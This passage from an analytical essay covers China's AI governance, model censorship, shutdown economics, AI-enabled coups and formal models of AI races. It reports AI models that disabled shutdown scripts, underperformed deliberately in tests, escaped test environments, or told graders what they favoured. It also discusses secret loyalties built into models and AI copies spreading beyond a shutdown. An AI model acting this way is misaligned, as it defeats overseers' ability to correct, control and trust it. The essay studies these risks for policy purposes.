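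A model that can tell the story in English evidently still has the information and has learned when to withhold it. The Chinese models also refused by topic, turning down even the plainest question about what happened at Tiananmen, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more as questions became more provocative. People who read 128 Chinese answers from four models found four quite different ways of handling the same questions, so it looks as if each company found its own way to meet the state's requirements.

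Counting refusals misses much of the censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) asked models for the same kinds of help with collective action in China, a foreign country or a made-up one. In Chinese, the models often avoided helping without refusing, for instance by sending the user to official channels. Such deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

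But China's regulation of AI doesn't explain every answer that favors the Chinese state. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) compared nine models that work with images as well as text, some Chinese and some not, in 21,708 trials. All nine used the Chinese state's framing more often when prompted in Chinese, by between 3.2 and 26.3 percentage points, a result that held with two different AI judges. No Chinese regulator approved the foreign models, so the language must account for part of the effect. A likely reason is that models learn Chinese from text that censors have already screened. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts found in 2021 that language software trained on Baidu's censored encyclopedia associated "democracy" with more negative words than software trained on Chinese Wikipedia did.

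Refusals can overstate how much the state controls a model. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures and found that Chinese models refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Yet Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more in Chinese. Some answers counted as refusals only stated that the model did not know of the person.

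This matters to the race argument because censorship is an easy case of control. Officials can list the forbidden subjects in advance, write 2,000 questions and check the answers, but they can't do the same for a war or a cyber campaign, where an AI would face situations nobody had foreseen. If companies still need extra filters and monthly clean-ups to keep chatbots off a known list of topics, the state has no grounds for confidence that it could control an AI in those situations.

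### What published weights give away

The state loses even this control once a company publishes a model's weights. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 subjects that China censors, and released the result as R1 1776. The new version discussed Tiananmen and Taiwan freely, and its reasoning scores barely changed. However, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that some refusals in line with the Party's views came back when a smaller version of the model was compressed. Still, China could not stop a foreign company from removing most of the censorship from a Chinese model in a few weeks.

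A government can punish a company for releasing an open model or forbid the next release, but it can't recall copies from thousands of computers around the world. Americans can use those copies too. Hugging Face, an American company, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. The United States also has far more computing power, so in a crisis it could probably run more copies of a Chinese open model than China could.

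Beijing chose this policy knowingly. The State Council (2025) promotes open-source AI in its "AI Plus" plan, and President Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source" in a July 2026 speech excerpted in Dangjian.cn's *学习语｜让人工智能成为促进共同繁荣、维护共同安全的一个重要动力源* (2026). China benefits because foreign developers build on Chinese models and American companies find it harder to charge high prices.

China could still gain a secret lead. The state could order a company to withhold its best model and give it to the army first, and since it blocked the Manus sale, it would probably be willing to do so. The race argument depends on China withholding its best models at some point, because a country can't dominate the world with a model that everyone else can download. If that happened, outsiders might notice that a company known for open releases had suddenly stopped publishing its models.

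### Chen Yixin's six risks

On September 13, 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in the CAC's magazine. Chen runs China's main intelligence agency, so the order of his worries is revealing. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces his list:

1. Hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
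2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and more automatic. Chen names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies can collect more secrets with AI, and careless Chinese users hand sensitive data to foreign AI products.
4. Countries with a lead in AI use sanctions and closed systems to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms and automatic decisions disrupt society and make it hard to say who is responsible.
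6. Whoever has better algorithms will gain the initiative in war.

Chen says the first of these threatens "China's political, institutional and ideological security", in the translation given by China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) gives the example of a fake video of Xi saying something he never said. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) observes that human extinction doesn't come up. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026) says the Party worries most about losing political control.

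Chen treats AI mostly as a tool that the wrong people might use. He comes closest to the technical problem when he warns that outsiders could take over OpenClaw agents, the open-source "lobsters" that became a craze in China early in 2026, but the danger there is still a human taking control. His essay suggests that the security services are watching for people who misuse or take over AI, and not for a model that quietly misleads its own developers. Other parts of the state, however, do plan for AI that escapes control altogether.

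The state also has a lot of AI use to monitor. According to Chen, more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June, and AI systems there were processing over 140 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, every day.

### When pulling the plug would work

In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo reports that some people in Beijing have a simple answer to the fear of rogue AI, which is to shut it down, impose an internet blackout and haul in whoever was responsible.

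The Chinese state could shut down AI systems on a scale that few democracies would attempt. After deadly riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, it cut the region's more than 20 million people off from most of the internet for about ten months. If a chatbot or a group of AI agents went wrong in a Chinese data centre, the police could close the building, and no court would stop them.

A shutdown would work only if officials noticed the problem in time and could reach the AI. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own break-ins, and Chinese companies have no obvious advantage in detecting theirs. Switching off a data centre in Guizhou would not stop a copy running on rented machines in Malaysia, and a blackout inside China would leave that copy free to act everywhere else. A more capable AI might also anticipate the shutdown and spread first, so shutdowns would be less useful against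 more dangerous systems.

The harm a shutdown would do also affects when officials should order one. Suppose they think there is a probability *p* that a system is out of control, that it would do harm *H* if so, and that shutting it down would do harm *C*. They should shut it down when *pH* > *C*, or when *p* > *C*/*H*. If *H* is 100 and *C* is 1, they should act once *p* is above 1%. If the economy comes to depend on the system and *C* rises to 20, they should wait until *p* is above 20%, and by then it may be too late.

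China is raising *C* quickly. *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (Zhou, Wang and Li, 2026) reports that the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. The government wants adoption above 90% by 2030. A shutdown would be bearable for now, since agents are still too unstable over long tasks to enter the core of most businesses, according to an expert quoted in the article. That protection will disappear as agents improve.

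### AI that tells rulers what they want to hear

An AI can also mislead a ruler while obeying every order. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI will worsen an old weakness of dictatorships. Autocrats lack the elections and free press through which democratic leaders learn what has gone wrong. Citizens hide their opinions and officials report good news. If a ruler uses AI to analyse masses of data instead, the data still come from the same frightened society, so the AI repeats the distortions in a form that looks objective. The ruler acts on its analysis, people adapt to the new policy, and the next round of data is even more distorted.

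An example with invented numbers shows how AI could make misreporting by local officials worse. Suppose one county in five is in serious trouble, and local officials admit it half the time. A county that reports all is well then has an 11% chance of being in trouble. Now suppose an AI summarises these reports for the ruler and, having learned that its readers like good news, passes on only one bad report in five. The chance that a county described as doing well is in trouble rises to 18%, close to the 20% the ruler would have guessed without reading anything. If he believes the AI is neutral, he will also trust it more than he trusted the officials.

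A defender of the Chinese system could reply that AI can use evidence that officials find hard to fake, such as satellite images, electricity use and payments. The Party has long kept truthful internal reports for senior leaders while censoring the news for everyone else, and it could do the same with AI. GLM-Z1's English answers suggest the facts are still in the model, so building an honest version for the leadership would be technically easy.

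That reply addresses the problem of missing facts better than the problem of officials' fear. Some official has to commission the honest model, decide what counts as a good answer and show the results to Xi. If the forecasts make a favoured policy look bad, adjusting the model will be safer for that official than defending it. Models that learn to give whatever answers their graders favour, as the late version of o3 did, would make this problem worse even if no one gave an order.

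This argument is only partly reassuring for Americans. A badly informed ruler might run the economy poorly and lose the race, but he might also start a war over Taiwan because his AI predicted it would be short. Farrell, Newman and Wallace think AI makes dictators more dangerous for this reason.

### AI and coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could replace the many soldiers, officials and engineers whose help a plotter now needs to seize power. They describe three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could openly make AI systems loyal to that leader rather than to the institution. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until the person it served needed it. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

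Dictators have particular reason to worry about insiders. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed about two-thirds of them. If Xi ordered an AI for the army, he would have to trust the engineers who trained it, the officers who ran it and the security officials who inspected it. Any of them would find it hard to detect a secret loyalty in the model, because nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims from its weights.

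AI could just as well make coups harder. The ruler gets first choice of the technology, and software that reads every general's messages would make plots much harder to hide. He could also give the army, the police and his bodyguards AI from different companies and have each force watch the others, as dictators have long done without AI. This helps only if the models don't share a flaw, and armies that rulers divide for their own safety tend to fight badly.

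A policy of releasing open weights denies China exclusive use of its AI but may also protect its leaders, because no faction has a monopoly when every faction can download a nearly equal model. A secret military project would give China exclusive use but remove any such protection.

A coup might change little for the rest of the world. The AI would still be someone's tool, and China's new rulers might be more aggressive than the old ones. The danger of coups is a reason to doubt that a unified Chinese state would calmly use AI to rule the world, but it doesn't rule out someone in China using AI that way.

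### The American comparison

In early 2026 the US government found that it could not simply tell its own AI companies what to do. Anthropic let the Defense Department use Claude, including on classified networks, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a step normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours.

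Anthropic challenged the measures in court. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked them, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. A Chinese company in the same position could not have argued with the army in public and would have had little chance of winning in a Chinese court.

The dispute can be read as a failure of American control or as a safeguard that worked. A company's veto is inconvenient for a government that wants to use AI against its rivals immediately, but citizens who fear an AI-enabled coup should welcome it. Still, a private company's veto is a poor substitute for law, and OpenAI's quick agreement shows that one refusal may achieve little when a competitor is ready to take the company's place.

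The US government would face many of the same problems as China's. American companies have released model weights that nobody can withdraw, and American officials depend on developers to tell them what an unreleased model can do. Presidents also prefer to hear good news. A secret loyalty in an AI model would be as hard to detect in the Pentagon as in Beijing. China differs in its political content test, its power to keep a founder from leaving the country, and its lack of a court or newspaper that could expose a leader's misuse of AI.

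The Chinese government probably has more political control over its country's AI companies than the American government has over its own. If a Chinese company built an obedient superintelligence and kept it secret, the Party would very likely get to direct it. The American government would not automatically get to direct one if an American company did the same, although people who want the United States to win the race often talk as if it would.

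## Would China build advanced AI whatever the risk?

The race argument also assumes that China will build advanced AI whatever the United States does. People who say this may mean any of three things:

- China wants advanced AI.
- China is racing to build superintelligence.
- China would carry on even if it believed that superintelligence could escape human control and other countries had stopped.

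American restraint is futile only if China would keep building advanced AI regardless. A country can want advanced AI but be content to build it slowly, and may be racing only because its rival is. If China would stop when the United States did, the two are in the assurance game described earlier.

China wants advanced AI. Yu Xiaohui (2026), the head of a state research academy, writes in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* that President Xi Jinping has twice chaired Politburo study sessions on AI and calls its faster development a strategic question. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), another survey in the journal, places China in the first tier of AI powers and at a critical moment. Local governments offer AI companies money and cheaper rent. But we can't infer from this enthusiasm what China would do about a danger it took seriously.

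### What Chinese officials say about losing control

The first official warning came in September 2024, in the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. According to The Straits Times, the document said nobody could rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version added that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

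A third version followed on September 14, 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says AI is already showing a tendency to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did badly in tests, and broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also calls promoting innovation the first priority.

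The frameworks are not laws. Companies and research institutes help TC260 write them, under the guidance of the internet regulator, the CAC. In the Carnegie Endowment article *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and read the 2025 version as a statement of what technical experts and policy advisers think. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that the CAC keeps its influence over AI policy through these annual updates. So the frameworks are good evidence that well-informed people around the regulator worry about loss of control, but weaker evidence of what the leadership thinks.

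Xi said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, that AI should "always remain under human control". Nobody in China has more authority, and the September framework repeats his words, but the phrase commits the country to very little because no government wants AI outside human control. In the same speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website (2026), *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳*, said that AI development would stagnate without speed and be reckless without steadiness.

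The strongest wording appeared in *Qiushi* on November 16. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that the article warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. (Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".) Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* is the Party's main theory journal, so it carries more weight than a standards committee but less than Xi. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for a slowdown.

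Over two years, the warnings have become more urgent, and they now come from the president and the Party's journal as well as a standards committee. China's leaders must have heard of the danger by now, but it's unclear how much they believe it.

### Beijing's answer to pacing

When Amodei proposed in September that the world slow down together, China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times attacked the plan as a Cold War tactic. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, says in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

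This is weaker evidence than it looks that China would carry on regardless, because Amodei hadn't offered China an equal pause. He wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and to tighten the controls on chips, which some analysts already regard as a slowdown that the United States imposes on China alone. A government that refuses a deal that would keep it in second place might still accept one that treated both sides alike. We don't know whether China would, because the United States has never stopped and waited to see what China did.

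The same week, China published the framework that warns about self-improving AI. Gabriel Wagner, who works on Chinese AI governance at the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more common ground than people might assume.

However, running fast and steadily is not an offer to slow down. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*. Zhong described loss of control as a real risk but insisted that the answer was better governance and certainly not a refusal to develop AI. Zhong blamed the American preference for markets over safety. This reading is convenient for Beijing because it treats loss of control as a problem that other countries cause.

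### What Chinese laboratories want

The laboratories are more openly ambitious than the state. According to Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), a transcript leaked from a closed investor meeting in May 2026 suggests that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Moonshot says its goals are AGI and globalisation. In January, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next, where senior figures from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent also spoke (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

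Some Chinese AI companies also talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which would govern its own improvement without human intervention.

Some of this is probably salesmanship, since founders who want money have good reason to promise AGI. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they have little reason to fear what they are building, because AI about as capable as a person sounds manageable.

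They may also expect to reach advanced AI by a different route. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI arriving slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans imagine a sudden leap in software. Each vision suits its country's resources, since China is short of chips but strong in robotics. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), Hannas, Chang and Chou report that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring such alternatives to large language models. Progress through robots would probably be slower and easier to notice than progress made entirely inside a data centre, though Qian warns that neither country is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

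The companies' safety record was poor until recently. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found a safety report from the developer for only 3.6% of them. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including tests by outsiders, and DeepSeek has paid a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a small sacrifice that a company determined to press on whatever the risk would not have made.

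Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, says recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe. In September 2026, ChinaTalk reported that a DeepSeek researcher said he had no choice but to join the race. He might say this whether or not he would stop if others did, and Americans say much the same about China. One employee's remark can't settle what his government would do, but it fits poorly with the idea that China would pursue advanced AI even without a rival.

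### How specialists read the record

Most specialists who have studied the question doubt that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. Sheehan told Thompson that China's leaders care about AI far more than any other technology, but value it for what it can do for many industries, whereas Americans judge every new result by whether it means AGI is close. Lohn (2026) likewise testified to a congressional commission on China that the country appears to be in a different race from American companies, which want the most capable systems regardless of cost. The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng approves of this difference in *China's AI Strategy*, where he contrasts China's practical, specialised systems with speculative breakthroughs towards AGI and compares the AI boom to the dot-com bubble.

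Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He says they see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard work on alignment and security to the Americans and then copy it.

Chorzempa and Sheehan could both be right, because Chorzempa is talking about companies and Sheehan about political leaders. A company might build something close to superintelligence before China's leaders had decided whether they wanted it. China's rules on public chatbots wouldn't prevent this, since they don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

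Kyle Chan, whose testimony on China's economic aims came up earlier, says Chinese policymakers are not "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is near and will change everything. The broadcaster CNA (2026) similarly describes them as seeing AI as powerful but governable. Leaders who don't expect superintelligence have no reason to race for it, but they also have no reason to give anything up to prevent it. If China does keep developing advanced AI despite the risk, the most likely reason is that its leaders don't quite believe in the danger. That would be much easier to change than a settled willingness to risk everything.

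*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) describes how China came to take climate change seriously. For years China resisted binding limits on its emissions, and some Chinese commentators called climate change a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold the country back. Then 12 government agencies spent four years studying the effects on China. Their 2006 report found that warming was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply. By 2011 clean technology was a core part of the five-year plan, and the talk of conspiracy had stopped. Chan concludes that Beijing will take AI risks seriously once it sees them as a threat to China rather than a foreign demand.

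The comparison with climate policy is a good guide to how Beijing changes its mind, but it offers less hope that China would slow AI in time. Clean technology gave China new industries and reduced its dependence on imported oil, while slowing AI would bring no such benefits. China's emissions also kept rising for many years after the 2006 report. And China took about two decades to change course after joining the UN's climate panel in 1988, which may be longer than anyone has with AI.

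Thorbecke suggests that the Party has a motive for restraint that doesn't depend on foreign pressure or profit. It is obsessed with control, and AI that nobody controls would threaten its rule. This is the best reason to doubt that China would knowingly go on building such AI after others had stopped. It isn't conclusive, because leaders often believe a danger is real but assume that their own people will handle it, as some American developers do.

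### The view from Beijing

An official in Beijing would find plenty of evidence that the United States would build superintelligence whatever the risk in what Trump, Bessent and Aschenbrenner have said about winning. The official could make the same argument for racing, with the two countries' names swapped.

American actions support the same conclusion. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, traces U.S. policy from the first Trump administration's blacklisting of Huawei, through Biden's "small yard, high fence", to reports that Washington has considered banning Chinese models. China's safety framework lists other countries' export controls among the risks of AI because they can cut off the supply of chips and software.

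Military use of AI also worries Beijing. In April the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in *Qiushi* that AI's role in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran showed its tremendous impact on future wars, according to Trivium China (2026). In an essay published in Shanghai in September, Zhou Li (2026) wrote that the United States treats AI as a vital tool of national security. Zhou took the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic as a sign of deep conflict inside the American government over who controls AI.

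Americans write about China in a similar way. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that the Party can use Chinese AI directly, and that the spread of Chinese models gives it leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". By that standard, nothing China did with its AI would look harmless. A Chinese analyst could make the same argument about American models.

Political scientists call this a security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. A state that feels threatened arms itself for protection. Its rival can't be sure of the motive and arms too, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Both may end up less safe, even if neither meant to attack.

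The assurance game shows how a defensive step can start this. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would hold back if China did. With the payoffs used earlier, China should hold back whenever the chance is above one half. Now Washington tightens its chip controls. Suppose a United States bent on domination would do this 90% of the time, and one that only wanted to be safe would do it half the time. Beijing should lower its estimate to

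(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 45%,

and race. The numbers are invented, but they show that China needn't be paranoid or aggressive to react this way. Washington will then see China racing and conclude that it was right to tighten the controls.

Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds security flaws for Firefox's developers to fix can also find them for an attacker. Secrecy adds to the problem. Lohn points out that China can't try out Anthropic's Mythos, so it would have to steal the model to learn what it can do.

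This doesn't prove that chip controls are a mistake, because they slow China down as well as making it more suspicious. If China would race whatever others did, the added suspicion does no harm and the delay is useful. But if China would hold back when others did, the controls may destroy the trust needed for that to happen. People who favour the controls because they think China will never stop are therefore relying on the claim with the least evidence.

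### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has twice raced against a rival that turned out to be far behind. In 1939 physicists who had fled Europe warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. They had good reason to worry, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin the year before. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war. German physicists carried on with small reactor experiments but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The American project grew to employ more than 100,000 people.

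The United States raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans had made little progress. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because the reason for it had gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The project helped a real rival, the Soviet Union, which had spies inside it and tested a close copy of the bomb in 1949.

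A defender of racing can fairly reply that the Americans couldn't have known this in 1939, and that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. Racing was a reasonable precaution. But a bomb doesn't act on its own, and advanced AI might. Racing to build AI is a much weaker precaution if the AI may be as dangerous to the country that builds it as the rival is.

The American belief in a missile gap with the Soviet Union was less excusable. After the Soviets launched Sputnik in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that their factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped analysts cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true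 number was about four. The United States was far ahead but still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the Soviet Union's actual weakness.

Khrushchev's boasts are a reason to be skeptical when Chinese founders promise investors AGI. The case also shows that a race can continue even after better information corrects the mistake behind it, because by then companies, armed services and politicians depend on the race.

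States also make the opposite mistake. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. This is the best precedent for fearing that a rival would carry on after others stopped, and anyone who proposes trusting China's good intentions on AI has to address it.

The precedent is inexact, because anthrax in a Soviet laboratory could kill the people nearby but couldn't take over the Soviet state. Soviet officials also seem to have believed that the Americans had kept a secret programme, and the treaty gave neither side a way to check. If so, the Soviet Union may have cheated partly because it thought it was still in a race.

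## The basic model of a race that trades safety for speed

In the payoff table used earlier, a state can either race or hold back. Developers in a real race also choose how careful to be, and each month they spend on testing gives a rival a chance to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this choice, and other researchers have been extending it since.

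### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

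*μ* measures how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. A team that drops from total safety to none adds 1 to its score. If *μ* is 10, that gain will rarely make up for a lack of ability. If *μ* is 0.1, a team with no safety always beats a fully careful one, however able the careful one is.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. Enmity therefore quantifies the second premise of the race argument, that the rival's victory would be much worse than ours.

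### When nobody knows who is ahead

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Armstrong and colleagues thought this assumption was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team, the probability that the AI works, while a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Winning is therefore worth *se* more than losing, so the cut gains the team *εse*/*μ*.

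The cut also has a cost. The team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work. This costs it *ε*/*n*. The team goes on cutting as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and stops when they are equal:

*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If *μ* is at least *en*, even a small cut in safety isn't worth making, so every team chooses total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which rises with enmity and the number of teams and falls as ability becomes more important. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both choose *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If *e* is 0.5 instead, the chance of disaster is zero.

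### When teams know more

If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals', it chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and *e* = 1, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with 0.2 chooses 0.1. The weak team is more reckless because it will seldom win, so the risk it adds to its own AI seldom costs it anything. The most capable team always wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *nμ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)], as long as *μ* is no more than *en* − *e* + 1.

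If every team's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams, *Δ*, matters. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety *s*, the runner-up has to choose a safety level below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up, which is at least as much if *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *Δ*/*e*, the highest safety level at which the runner-up stays behind, or total safety if *Δ* is larger than *e*.

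At *e* = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, which matches Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. But at *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety can be twice its lead, because the runner-up would rather live with a rival's safe AI than win with a dangerous one of its own. Amodei's limit is therefore strict only between rivals who hate losing as much as a disaster.

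Averaging over all possible gaps gives a chance of disaster of 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] when *μ* is no more than *e*. When *μ* is larger, some leads allow total safety, and the chance is the same formula plus (*μ* − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*<sup>*n*</sup>]. The table gives some examples.

| Teams | *μ* | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
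| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. Such a team must choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in, and with two teams its even chance of winning gives it a reason to keep that level high. If it learns that its capability is only 0.3, its chance of winning falls to 30% and it has less reason to be careful. At *e* = 0.5, it drops its safety to 0.2. Stronger teams know that weaker ones will do this and cut their own safety to stay ahead, so even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.67.

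Whether public information is worse than private information depends on the model's parameters. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the teams' capabilities differ by more than 0.5 a quarter of the time, and the leader can then be completely safe because everyone can see its lead. When *μ* is higher, so that capability matters more, private information is better. A winner that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team can win only if all *n* teams are weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/*μ*<sup>*n*</sup>. A winner that can see its rivals' capabilities takes risks if any rival is close behind, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/*μ*.

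Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to protect its prize. The exception is a race with private information in which ability matters a lot. Extra teams then lower the risk, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

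Armstrong and colleagues conclude that governments could reduce the danger by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also see a case for secrecy in some races but acknowledge that it makes trust harder to build.

### Total safety is always available

Any team in this model, however weak, can have total safety by choosing *s* = 1, which lowers its score by one point. If it still wins, its AI is certain to work as a tool. Disasters happen only when a team gives up safety for speed. The model therefore can't support the claim that a state could control advanced AI, because it assumes that a careful enough state could.

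The two zeros in the table depend on this assumption. If nobody knew how to get *s* above 0.6, both would become 40%, and trust between the teams could not reduce them. A race needs a different model if even a careful winner may not control the prize.

The model also assumes that teams know exactly how safe they are, which real developers don't. OpenAI didn't know that some of the exercises it had set its agents were impossible, so it didn't knowingly accept a particular level of risk that they would attack Hugging Face. A developer may believe it has chosen *s* = 0.9 when the true figure is 0.5, and slowing down helps only if it uses the time to learn how safe it really is.

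### When regulation helps

Developers in the 2013 model choose once, whereas *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into many steps. A developer that ignores safety moves *v* times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The paper simulates 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

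In a short race, where the final prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, two careless developers share the prize *v* times sooner than two careful ones but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. They do better than the careful pair if *v*(1 − *p*) is more than 1, which means *p* is below 1 − 1/*v*. But a careless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness spreads even when it makes everyone worse off. It stops spreading only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

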